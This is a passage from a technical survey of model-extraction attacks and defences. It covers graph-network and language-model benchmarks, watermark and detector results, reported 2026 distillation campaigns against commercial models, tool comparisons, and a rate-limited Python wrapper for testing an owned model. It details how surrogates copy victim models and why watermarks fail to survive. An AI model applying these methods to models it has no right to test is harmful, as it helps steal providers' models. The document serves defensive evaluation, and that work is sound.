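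The encoder can have random weights, because averaging over neighbours already reveals useful patterns. In earlier research on a large network of Reddit posts, a random encoder gave 93.3% accuracy and a trained one 94.0%. The gap was wider on Cora, where the random encoder gave 69.3% and the trained one 82.3%. For graphs like Cora, where the nodes to classify are already part of the training graph, the attacker therefore trains the encoder on the unlabelled data.

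With 100 queries, the surrogate reached 91% accuracy on a physics network. Podhajski's team estimate that the best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and more detailed answers from the victim. Their attacker has a considerable advantage, unlabelled data from the victim's own distribution. Still, an owner who plans to rely on a strict query limit should test this attack too. The team's code is public.

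### Watermarks after extraction

Many of the defences in *GraphIP-Bench* are meant to help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy. One such defence, a watermark, is a secret behaviour that the owner trains into the model. In the BackdoorWM method, for example, the owner adds a pattern to the features of some nodes and trains the model to assign those nodes to a preset class. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it nodes with the pattern and counts how many it assigns to that class.

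The benchmark team ran every attack on every defended victim and then checked each surrogate for the mark. These are the results on Computers at the 0.25× budget:

| Defence | Median fidelity of surrogates | Verification on the victim | Verification on surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 71.1% | 100% | 59.2% |
| RandomWM | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7% |
| SurviveWM | 74.6% | 100% | 10.0% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
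| Integrity | 49.1% | 100% | 48.0% |

The first four are watermarks, and all of them lose much or all of their signal, probably because the attacker trains the surrogate on answers to ordinary queries. If none of those queries contains the secret pattern, the surrogate doesn't learn how to respond to it, so it can match the victim on 85% of normal nodes and still fail the ownership test. Failed copying can't explain the loss for RandomWM and ImperceptibleWM, because their surrogates mostly agreed with the victim.

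Testing the protected model shows only that the owner embedded the watermark. In a dispute, the owner has to check for it in someone else's model. An owner who saw the four perfect scores in the third column might choose ImperceptibleWM and then have no evidence that the other model was copied.

Integrity, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and records its answers to selected queries as a fingerprint. The 100% figure comes from comparing the fingerprint with itself, so any model would reach 100%.

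#### Reading a verification score

To interpret a score like 59.2%, the owner needs to know what an unrelated model would score. If a watermark used random labels from ten classes, an unrelated model would match about 10% of them by chance, so 10.0% or 14.7% is little evidence of copying. The chance level can be much higher when the watermark uses a single class. In the one-answer runs above, the Computers victims assigned about 40% of the test nodes to one class. If BackdoorWM's preset class were that one, an unrelated model might score around 40%. An owner can measure the chance level by running the ownership check on several models trained independently of the victim.

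BackdoorWM's partial success on Computers also did not carry over to RomanEmpire, where verification on surrogates did not exceed 5.9% in any of the nine combinations of query budget and output type tested.

The SurviveWM paper reported that its watermark survives extraction, but it used a different task and a yes-or-no measure of success. *GraphIP-Bench* repeated the test under the original conditions for SurviveWM and BackdoorWM, and the evidence for both watermarks again weakened. Verification can fail even on the protected model. Across seven graphs, median verification on the victim was only 21.8% for SurviveWM and 72.0% for RandomWM, so their perfect scores on Computers are not typical.

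#### Defences that change the answers

The other seven defences try to make the victim's answers less useful. Returning only the top class does not reduce accuracy for ordinary users, but it also does not weaken attacks such as MEA0 that train on labels. Among the defences that add noise or round the scores, only rounding to two bits substantially reduced fidelity. The victim's accuracy with this defence was 73.3% on Cora and 53.9% on CiteSeer, another citation network, compared with 79.6% and 68.8% when it returned only the top class.

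Defences that look for suspicious queries can reduce accuracy more. AdaptMisinfo, for example, gives misleading answers to queries that look unusual. Accuracy on Cora was 41.0% with this defence because many normal queries also looked unusual. PRADA, the detector used in the ActiveThief experiments, reduced accuracy by a similar amount on Cora but not at all on CiteSeer. PRADA was built for image classifiers, so these results apply to the benchmark's adaptation of it.

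### Testing another graph model

PyGIP's base attack class accepts a dataset and an optional path to a saved model. It has no equivalent of ART's `BlackBoxClassifier`, so a tester cannot simply supply a function that calls a remote service. In the AdvMEA code, the victim is an object that takes a graph and its features and returns scores. A tester could probably replace this object with one that forwards the graph and features to the remote service, but would have to edit the attack class.

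Loading a saved model is easier, but AdvMEA creates its own standard GCN and then fills in the saved weights, so a model with a different architecture will not load. Like ART's Kubeflow component, AdvMEA also calls `torch.load()` without `weights_only=True`, which is unsafe with older PyTorch versions.

To use a new graph, the tester writes a subclass of PyGIP's `Dataset` that supplies the features, true labels and data splits. The PyGIP page for the MEA attacks lists only seven permitted datasets, and the base class checks the dataset's name against such lists. If the installed version still has this restriction, the tester must add the new name to the list.

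Graph size can be a harder limit, because AdvMEA stores the edges as a full table with one row and one column per node. For OGBN-Arxiv, the largest graph in the benchmark, that table has 28.7 billion entries and takes about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. A graph with a million nodes would need about four terabytes. Attacks that sample nodes may scale better, but the benchmark contains no graph large enough to test this.

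Scores from the library may also differ from those in the original papers. On Cora, GraphIP-Bench reports 94.8% for its version of MEA2, 13.9 points above the published 80.9%, while its version of AdvMEA scored about 12 points below the published result. The splits and budgets differed, so these gaps do not necessarily indicate an error.

The *GraphIP-Bench* scripts save the seed, accuracy, fidelity and F1 of every run. When a standard deviation is large, the individual runs are worth checking, because a mean of 67% can include a failed run or one with a broken victim. The victim's own accuracy should be reported with these scores.

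PyGIP 1.2.0 has a licence for non-commercial use, so a company needs a separate agreement before testing its own products with it.

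## MEA-Bench: extraction of language models through text

MEA-Bench tests extraction from language models. It is the code and data behind Liu and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of six attacks. A language model asked about a leaf might write one sentence or a whole page, while the leaf classifier can give only three answers.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, but a text-only service returns only the chosen one, so the attacker doesn't get confidence scores like those Black-Box Ripper needs. However, a 300-token reply shows the attacker 300 of the model's choices, compared with one for a hard label.

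The surrogate's starting point also matters more for language models than for the image networks in earlier sections. Those networks could not do the victim's task until the attack trained them, even if they had been pretrained on other photographs. An attacker copying a language model would normally start from a free model that already answers most questions well, so a good score after the attack may come mostly from the starting model.

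### Four stages and a shared pool of prompts

Liu's team divide extraction into four stages and sort the defences by when they act.

| Stage | What happens | What a defence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query acquisition | The attacker selects or writes prompts | Look for suspicious prompts |
| Victim interaction | The victim returns text | Alter the text |
| Surrogate training | The attacker trains on the prompts and responses | Nothing, since the owner has no access |
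| Evaluation | The tester measures the surrogate | Check whether a model is a copy |

In the main experiment, the victim is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and every surrogate starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model also from Meta. Each attack is limited to 1,000 queries.

The attacker's prompts come from a pool of 100,000. Real chatbot users wrote 80% of them, and the rest are questions from eleven public data sets, without the answers. Training questions related to five of the six accuracy tests make up less than 9% of the pool and give the attacker a mild advantage.

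### How the attacks get prompts and train the surrogate

SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD send prompts from the pool unchanged, and Model Leeching puts pool prompts into a template. QEDKS writes most of its own. It expands three seed questions into 498 prompts based on templates and 499 follow-up questions to the victim's answers. (A newer attack outside the benchmark, *MapSteal* (2026), also grows its questions from a set of starting ones.)

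SeqKD, Model Leeching and QEDKS train the surrogate to imitate the victim's text. If the victim answers prompt $x$ with tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_T$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log s(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the victim's next token. This is the cross-entropy from the first section with a hard label for every token. Suppose the victim writes three tokens, to which the surrogate gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, and it falls as those probabilities rise.

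SeqKD and QEDKS train on complete responses. Model Leeching extracts the answer from each response and trains on that alone.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of plain imitation. The surrogate sees good responses but never learns what to avoid. It is also trained only to continue the victim's text, but in use it must continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. The other three attacks try to fix these weaknesses by using responses the surrogate wrote.

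SODA pairs the victim's response $y^+$ with the surrogate's own response $y^-$ to the same prompt. Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{s(y^+\mid x)}{s_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{s(y^-\mid x)}{s_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the surrogate at the start of this phase, and $\beta$ is 0.1 in MEA-Bench. Both ratios begin at 1, so the loss begins at 0.69. If training makes the victim's response about 150 times as likely and the surrogate's own response about 150 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.31. The probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes to each token's probability can produce changes of that size.

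MEA-Bench's version of SODA takes the rejected responses from a surrogate already trained with SeqKD, while Chen and colleagues took them from the untrained model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, replacing the rejected responses partway through with newer ones lowered the final scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The benchmark's version may therefore be somewhat weaker than the original.

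In LoRD, the surrogate generates two candidate responses to each prompt, and the victim's response helps determine which one training favours. The attack repeats this with new candidates as the surrogate changes.

GAD adds a second model, a discriminator, which gives each response a score $D$. The discriminator learns to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y^+)-D(y^-)\big),$$

and so to score the victim's responses above the surrogate's. The surrogate learns to maximise the same quantity. Like the game between generator and surrogate in data-free extraction, this can be unstable and slow. Chen's team measured about 40 hours of training for GAD and four for SODA, on eight high-end graphics cards.

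### Accuracy, similarity and repetition

Since exact matches are rare, the benchmark measures text similarity instead of fidelity. It sends 3,000 new prompts to both models and compares the responses with BERTScore. This measure turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches it with the most similar token in the other response. It averages these similarities in both directions and combines the two averages into a score $F$. Since even unrelated English texts score highly, the benchmark rescales the result to

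$$\frac{F-b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is a typical score for unrelated texts. If $b$ were 0.83, a raw score of 0.89 would become 0.35. Negative scores are possible.

Two answers can score highly on text similarity and still disagree on the point that matters, as with "This leaf has rust" and "This leaf has mildew."

Accuracy is the average score over six public tests. Five are multiple choice, and the surrogate's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so it does not have to generate text. The sixth, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions.

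The third measure, Rep-4, is the share of four-word sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one. "The leaf has rust the leaf has rust" contains five such sequences, and the last repeats the first, so its score is 0.2.

### Results with 1,000 queries

| Attack | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
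| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SODA has the highest accuracy, but it leads SeqKD by only 0.02 points. It solved three more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and four fewer of the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The paper also reports another SeqKD run with the same models and budget, which reached 58.29% accuracy and a similarity of 0.374. Liu's team do not explain why the two SeqKD runs differ. The difference is far larger than the gaps between the top three attacks, so the order of those three means very little.

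Model Leeching's results show that a surrogate can be accurate while responding very differently from its victim. Its surrogate scored highest of the six on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 63.35%, but lowest on GSM8K, with 77.48% compared with 84.84% for SeqKD. Training on extracted answers probably taught it to reply briefly. Short replies do no harm on MMLU, where the model only has to rank options, but they are unlike the victim's and may leave out the working that a mathematics problem needs.

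GAD scored highest on GSM8K (86.05%) and WinoGrande, but more than half of the four-word sequences in its typical response were repeats. Those two scores do not reflect the poor quality of its text.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt choice either, because differences in training could also explain the gap between SeqKD's and QEDKS's scores. Both methods imitate complete responses, but QEDKS goes through its data twice, with smaller batches and a learning rate ten times as high. With 1,000 queries, QEDKS updates the surrogate about 125 times and SeqKD about 31 times.

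### The missing starting score

Neither the main tables nor the appendices give the accuracy or similarity of Llama-3.1-8B before extraction, and the tables also omit the victim's accuracy. Without these figures, readers cannot tell from the results how much capability the attacks transferred. For example, if the victim scored 80% and the surrogate finished at 61%, the attack would have closed 37% of the gap if the surrogate had started at 50%, but only 5% if it had started at 60%.

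The SeqKD run with 100 queries gives a rough estimate of the starting score. It makes only three or four small updates to a small set of added weights, so the surrogate should still be very close to the original model. The surrogate scored 60.70% accuracy and 0.343 similarity. With the same budget, the other three attacks in that experiment scored between 59.88% and 61.68% accuracy, with similarities from 0.337 to 0.350.

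The untouched model therefore probably scores around 61%, with a similarity of about 0.34. If so, none of the attacks in the main table transferred much, and LoRD and GAD made the surrogate worse. The high similarity would also be unsurprising, because Meta trained both models.

Published scores are a poor substitute for a baseline run. For the 8B model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 84.5% on GSM8K, almost the same as SeqKD's score after extraction. But it gives 83.4% on the science test ARC-Challenge, where no surrogate in MEA-Bench exceeded 56%. A gap that large must come mainly from differences in prompts and scoring method.

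Other research shows that a capable surrogate can improve, and that its starting score is worth reporting. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own. With GPT-5-Chat as the victim, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.9 before training and 51.8 after SODA. The victim scored 51.7, so a table of final scores alone would not have shown how close the untrained model already was. The original LoRD paper, *Yes, My LoRD* (2024), also measures the gain over the starting model. Its surrogates learned quickly from a few examples and then improved only slightly.

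A tester can fill the gap by running MEA-Bench's evaluation on the untouched surrogate and on the victim before any attack.

### Why more queries did not always help

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives accuracy, then similarity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
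| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

An image surrogate that starts with no knowledge of the task can gain a lot from more answers. Llama-3.1-8B already had most of the ability these tests measure, so further training could also damage it.

Every extra query gave Model Leeching another short answer to imitate, which moved its surrogate further from the victim's style and eventually lowered its accuracy too. QEDKS kept its similarity but lost accuracy. Its 10,000 prompts may have covered too few subjects because it builds them from a few seed questions.

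SeqKD and SODA kept their accuracy, but their similarity fell by more than half and their repetition rose from about 0.12 to more than 0.40. The paper does not identify the cause. The surrogates may have stopped ending their responses properly, which would make them repeat themselves in free text while still ranking multiple-choice options correctly. Reading a few dozen responses and counting how many run to the length limit would test this explanation.

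These results come from one pair of related models and do not show that large budgets are useless. The surrogate in the defence experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, had not been trained to follow instructions and probably had more to learn from its victim, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With 1,000 queries and no defence, QEDKS reached 63.34% accuracy in those experiments and SeqKD 57.62%, whereas SeqKD did better in the Llama experiment.

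### Four kinds of defence

The defences have different aims, so the benchmark gives each kind its own measure and does not combine the results into one score.

Query detectors look for signs of an attack in batches of 50 prompts. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS. Against SeqKD, which sends mostly ordinary user prompts, MMD flagged no batches and SEAT flagged one. PRADA, the detector from the ActiveThief experiments, flagged one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches. It also flagged one of the four batches of ordinary traffic, while MMD and SEAT flagged none. Four batches are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of ordinary batches would still have a 32% chance of flagging none of the four.

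Anti-distillation methods alter the victim's responses to make them less useful for training. MEA-Bench measures their effect by the change in the surrogate's accuracy and similarity. One method, ADS, lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and its similarity from 0.142 to −0.074. In the other eight combinations of method and attack, accuracy changed by about one point or less, and in two it rose.

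Provenance methods hide a statistical signal in the responses and later test a suspect model for it. None of the three gave useful evidence in MEA-Bench. ADFP found little or no signal in any surrogate. GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were all around $10^{-20}$, and the highest came from a surrogate trained on unmarked text. Similarly, most watermarks in GraphIP-Bench faded during extraction.

The third provenance method, Radioactivity, did not distinguish a QEDKS surrogate trained on watermarked responses from one trained on unmarked responses. The p-values were 0.000000025 and 0.000000026, respectively, and both appear to show a watermark. (A p-value is the probability of evidence at least that strong if there were no signal.) An owner who relied on this test could accuse someone whose model was never trained on watermarked responses.

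When the researchers rewrote the protected responses before training, some detector scores fell, but the surrogates also became less accurate and less similar to the victim.

Lineage verification leaves the responses alone and compares the finished models. DuFFin asks both models 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree.

| Model | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not extracted | 70.5% |
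| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, not extracted | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, not extracted | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the surrogate before extraction | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | 25.2% |

A reliable test would rank the three extracted models highest. Comparing each of them with each of the four others gives 12 pairs, and the extracted model scores higher in only two. Random guessing would put it higher in about six. Three of the four comparison models come from the victim's developer, which makes the test harder and may explain why the first two agree with the victim so often.

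This table also includes the before-and-after comparison that the Llama experiment lacks. On these questions, QEDKS brought the surrogate 19 points closer to the victim, while SeqKD and SODA brought it no closer.

### DistillGuard: one attack and nine defences

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences against a single attack, equivalent to SeqKD. The victim was Qwen3-14B, the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the budget was 10,000 prompts. The defences paraphrased the victim's responses, put deliberate errors into some of them, cut them short or removed the reasoning.

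Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics, where the surrogate's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its coding score rose slightly. Removing the reasoning also lowered the victim's own mathematics accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%, so paying customers would lose more than the attacker. MEA-Bench does not measure this loss.

Jiang concludes that most of these defences barely impair extraction. But DistillGuard's tables also omit the surrogate's score before training, and a defence can only reduce what the surrogate gains from training. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already write code nearly as well before training as after it, no defence would have appeared to work on the coding test.

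### Test budgets and the campaigns of 2026

Companies that sell access to language models report extraction attempts far larger than any of these experiments. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese companies made over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

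Sixteen million exchanges is 1,600 times MEA-Bench's largest query budget, but exchanges and benchmark queries are not equivalent. A query in MEA-Bench is one prompt with one response of at most 1,536 tokens, which the attacker uses as training text. Anthropic does not define an exchange. Its report describes campaigns aimed at coding and tool use, where one task can take many exchanges. In some exchanges, Claude graded responses for reinforcement learning, which none of the six attacks involves. The benchmark's flat results at 10,000 queries are therefore weak evidence about what these campaigns achieved.

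In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory that describes millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations as lacking a factual and legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The agencies recommend better detection, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering responses to suspected attackers. MEA-Bench and DistillGuard only weakly support altering responses, since most of the alterations they tested had little effect. Neither tested alterations designed for one known attacker.

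On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract the reasoning its models normally hide from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot AI without giving technical evidence.

OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of four per user. A detector that examined each account's prompts separately in batches of 50, the size used in MEA-Bench, would not have filled a batch for the average user. Anthropic identified campaigns against its models partly through shared payment methods, internet addresses and coordinated timing, none of which is available to the benchmark's detectors. The detectors' failure against SeqKD therefore does not mean that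 a provider would miss the same prompts in real traffic.

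## How the tools differ in attacks, victim interfaces and upkeep

The tables below compare the tools and research code as of late 2026. Attack families differ in how they get information. Some train a surrogate on the victim's answers to existing, altered or generated inputs, some recover parameters directly, and others measure the victim's hardware through side channels. A question mark means the point is not established.

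| Tool | Model types | Attack families | Victim interface | Answers it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Most classifiers | Existing inputs, parameter recovery | Model object, prediction function or stored answers | Labels, scores, logits |
| PrivacyRaven | Neural-network classifiers | Existing inputs, altered inputs in part | Prediction function | Labels |
| MET | Classifiers | Existing, altered and generated inputs | Model object | Labels, scores |
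| ML-Doctor | Image classifiers | Existing inputs | Model object and its training data | Scores |
| Amulet | Image and tabular classifiers, some text | Existing inputs | Model object | ? |
| PINCH | Image classifiers | Existing inputs, side channels | Scenario file | ? |
| Steal-ML | Logistic regression, decision trees, small networks | Parameter recovery | Scripts, some calling cloud services | Scores |
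| Knockoff Nets code | Image classifiers | Existing inputs | Saved model loaded by a script | Scores |
| Data-free extraction code | Image classifiers | Generated inputs | ? | Scores |
| Cryptanalytic code | Small ReLU networks | Parameter recovery | ? | 64-bit raw outputs |
| PyGIP and GraphIP-Bench | Graph neural networks | Existing and generated inputs | Model inside a benchmark | Labels, scores |
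| MEA-Bench | Language models | Existing and generated inputs | Text endpoint | Text |

The second table omits the data-free and cryptanalytic code because most of these points are not established for them.

| Tool | Surrogate framework | Defences | Measures | Licence | Latest release or code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Several, including PyTorch and Keras | Output changes, others for other threats | None for extraction | MIT | 1.20.1, July 2025; code changed December 2025 |
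| PrivacyRaven | PyTorch | None listed | Accuracy, fidelity | Apache 2.0 | July 2023 |
| MET | PyTorch | ? | Accuracy, fidelity | ? | ? (2021 thesis) |
| ML-Doctor | PyTorch | Two in the paper | Accuracy, fidelity | Non-commercial | ? |
| Amulet | PyTorch | Seven, two for proving ownership | Accuracy, fidelity, correct fidelity | Apache 2.0 | 0.6.0, date ? |
| PINCH | ? | ? | Fidelity, architecture match | ? | ? (2022 paper) |
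| Steal-ML | Theano for neural networks | ? | Fidelity | None named | ? |
| Knockoff Nets code | PyTorch | ? | Accuracy | LGPL 3.0 | December 2022 |
| PyGIP and GraphIP-Bench | PyTorch with a graph library | Ten methods in the benchmark | Accuracy, fidelity, F1, ownership checks, time, memory | Non-commercial (PyGIP) | PyGIP 1.2.0, date ? |
| MEA-Bench | PyTorch | Ten | Accuracy, text similarity, repetition, detector scores | ? | ? (October 2026 paper) |

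ART's broad framework support applies more to victims than to surrogates. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost among the supported frameworks, so a tree-based fraud model can be a victim. A scikit-learn model may fail as a surrogate because ART's wrapper passes extra training arguments straight to the model's own `fit` method, and most scikit-learn models don't accept the epochs and batch size that the extraction attacks set. A tester could write a small subclass that discards these arguments.

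### Counting attacks

*GraphIP-Bench* has twelve attacks and ART has three, but the two totals count different things. The benchmark treats different settings of one algorithm as separate methods, which is useful for comparing settings. By that rule, ART would have 13 attacks:

- CopycatCNN can train on labels or scores, which makes two.
- KnockoffNets can sample at random or adaptively with any of four reward options. Each of these five versions can use labels or scores, which makes ten.
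- FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction adds one.

A fairer method counts each algorithm once, with its variants listed under it. It separates complete implementations from partial ones and does not count wrappers around another tool's code.

| Tool | Headline number | Separate algorithms | Reason for the difference, or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 3 | 3 | With random sampling, KnockoffNets is nearly the same as CopycatCNN |
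| pepr | 2 | 0 new | Both are wrappers around ART's attacks |
| PrivacyRaven | 10 requested | 1 complete, 1 partial | Most of the requested attacks are missing |
| PINCH | 3 | 3 | Two recover only the architecture |
| GraphIP-Bench | 12 | 5 | Nine entries are variants from two papers |
| MEA-Bench | 6 | 5 complete, 1 partial | QEDKS lacks one part of the original |

Liu and colleagues disclose in their table of settings that they disabled QEDKS's perplexity scheduling, so MEA-Bench's results for QEDKS apply to a reduced version. (Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model.) Liu and colleagues also describe two "adaptive attacks", which rewrite the victim's responses before training. The total excludes these because they are extra steps that an attacker can add to an extraction attack.

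By this count, the twelve tools in the first table have about 30 attacks, including partial ones. At most about 25 of these are different algorithms, because three tools include Copycat and four include Knockoff Nets.

The twelve defences in *GraphIP-Bench* include one noise method at two strengths and one rounding method at two levels, so there are ten distinct methods. PyGIP's documentation lists six defence modules, one of which, a query detector called ATOM, is not in the benchmark.

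### Three kinds of victim interface

Suppose a tester has 64 photographs for the leaf classifier, of which 30 show healthy leaves, 20 show rust and 14 show mildew. The possible errors depend on how the tool connects to the victim.

#### A model object in the same process

MET, Amulet, ML-Doctor and ART's wrappers for PyTorch and Keras call the model directly. They pass the photographs as one array of shape (64, 3, 224, 224), and the model returns 64 rows of three numbers.

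The code that scales the pixels often belongs to the application around the model, so calling the model directly can skip it. The order of the array's dimensions can also be wrong. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the Keras wrapper defaults to having the colour channel last, while the wrapper for black-box neural networks defaults to having it first. Moving the channel dimension with `transpose` keeps each picture intact. `reshape` can also produce the right shape without an error, but it scrambles the pixels.

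The Keras wrapper also treats the model's outputs as probabilities unless the tester sets `use_logits=True`. Errors in label order are less likely here because the victim's output columns reach the attack unchanged, but the true labels used for testing must follow the same order.

A PyTorch model left in training mode can produce subtler errors. Dropout layers switch off random neurons, so the same photograph can get different answers. Batch-normalisation layers use averages over the whole batch, so each answer depends on the other photographs in it. Calling `model.eval()` before the attack prevents both problems.

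One call with this batch makes 64 queries, so a counter that adds one per call will greatly undercount them. Direct access can also make an attack unrealistically strong, because the attack code can read the victim's gradients. A wrapper that returns only plain numbers, like the one for the malware detector, removes that advantage.

#### A prediction function

With PrivacyRaven or ART's `BlackBoxClassifier`, the tester writes the function that receives the photographs. If this function calls a web service, the photographs may be preprocessed twice. For example, if ART and then the service divide each pixel by 255, a bright pixel of 200 becomes 0.78 and then 0.003, so the victim receives an almost black picture.

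Label order is a bigger risk here. The service might number its classes alphabetically (healthy, mildew, rust) while the tester's code uses healthy, rust, mildew. The code would then swap rust and mildew in every answer. Even if the victim classified all 64 photographs correctly, its measured accuracy would be 47% (30 out of 64). Fidelity could still be 100%, because the surrogate learns the swapped labels and the tester compares it with the same swapped answers. Matching classes by name instead of number prevents this.

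The documentation for `BlackBoxClassifier` in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) calls for one-hot output rows, but the class can also pass on scores. *ART BlackBox Classifier Lookup Table*, an example notebook, stores the raw outputs of a four-class network and uses them as the victim. The tester has to keep track of whether such scores are logits or probabilities.

The same notebook ends with a membership inference test that needs records from outside the training data. The code mistakenly takes these records from the training set and pairs them with labels from the test set. Both arrays have a valid format, so the code gives no warning.

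The query budget usually covers only the attack. If a tester uses 5,000 queries for extraction and then measures fidelity on 1,000 other photographs, the service receives 6,000 queries. Resending a failed batch of 64 adds to that total without providing more training data.

#### A model inside a fixed benchmark

In PyGIP, the tester supplies a dataset object instead of a batch. Suppose the 64 inputs are papers in Cora, a citation network. The victim usually receives the whole graph and returns a row for each of the 2,708 papers, and the attack keeps 64 of those rows. The query budget is meaningful only if the code ignores the other 2,644 rows.

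The benchmark's dataset class handles preprocessing and labels, which prevents many mistakes with the built-in graphs but can cause them with a new one. For example, a saved victim may have been trained on differently scaled features, or the labels may be in a different order from the nodes. The tester also has to split the new graph's nodes. *GraphIP-Bench* uses separate sets for training, validation, testing and queries, so that the attack never queries the nodes used to test its surrogate.

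MEA-Bench has a fixed protocol too, but it reaches the victim through a text endpoint that uses OpenAI's request format. 64 prompts produce 64 pieces of text, so label order doesn't matter, but formatting does because chat models need special markers around each message. Liu and colleagues store prompts without the markers and add them only when sending a request. If both the tester's code and the server add them, the victim receives two sets.

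Four of MEA-Bench's attacks share one stored set of victim responses, while Model Leeching and QEDKS each need their own. Running all six with a budget of 1,000 queries each therefore takes 3,000 queries instead of 6,000. Measuring text similarity takes another 3,000, so half of the queries to the victim come from the evaluation.

### Testing an owned model over a network

ART's example for IBM's cloud, *ART BlackBox Classifier*, has no retries, spending cap or pause between requests, and it doesn't save the answers. The following prediction function adds these for a leaf service that accepts one photograph per request:

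```python
import hashlib, os, sqlite3, time
import numpy as np
import requests

CLASSES = ["healthy", "rust", "mildew"]

class LeafService:
    def __init__(self, url, max_requests, pause):
        self.url, self.max_requests, self.pause = url, max_requests, pause
        self.headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["LEAF_KEY"]}
        self.db = sqlite3.connect("answers.db")
        self.db.execute("CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS sent (key TEXT)")
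        self.db.execute("CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS answers "
                        "(key TEXT PRIMARY KEY, label INTEGER)")

    def ask(self, image):
        key = hashlib.sha256(image.tobytes()).hexdigest()
        saved = self.db.execute("SELECT label FROM answers WHERE key = ?",
                                (key,)).fetchone()
        if saved:
            return saved[0]
        for attempt in range(3):
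            sent = self.db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sent").fetchone()[0]
            if sent >= self.max_requests:
                raise RuntimeError("request cap reached")
            with self.db:
                self.db.execute("INSERT INTO sent VALUES (?)", (key,))
            time.sleep(self.pause)
            reply = requests.post(self.url, json={"image": image.tolist()},
                                  headers=self.headers, timeout=30)
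            if reply.status_code in (429, 503):      # too many requests, or busy
                time.sleep(int(reply.headers.get("Retry-After", 60)))
                continue
            reply.raise_for_status()
            label = CLASSES.index(reply.json()["label"])
            with self.db:
                self.db.execute("INSERT INTO answers VALUES (?, ?)", (key, label))
            return label
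        raise RuntimeError("no answer after three attempts")

    def __call__(self, x):
        return np.eye(3)[[self.ask(image) for image in x]]
```

An object of this class can replace `query_victim` in the earlier ART example.

The code reads the access key from an environment variable, which keeps the key out of shared scripts and notebooks. Using a separate key for the test lets the service's operator tell test traffic from customer traffic and revoke access if something goes wrong. If another company hosts the model, that company's terms apply even though the tester owns the model.

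The tester should agree on a request rate with the operator and set `pause` to match. With a half-second pause, 6,000 photographs take at least 50 minutes. Using a test copy of the service is better still, because the extra load can't slow down the live service for customers.

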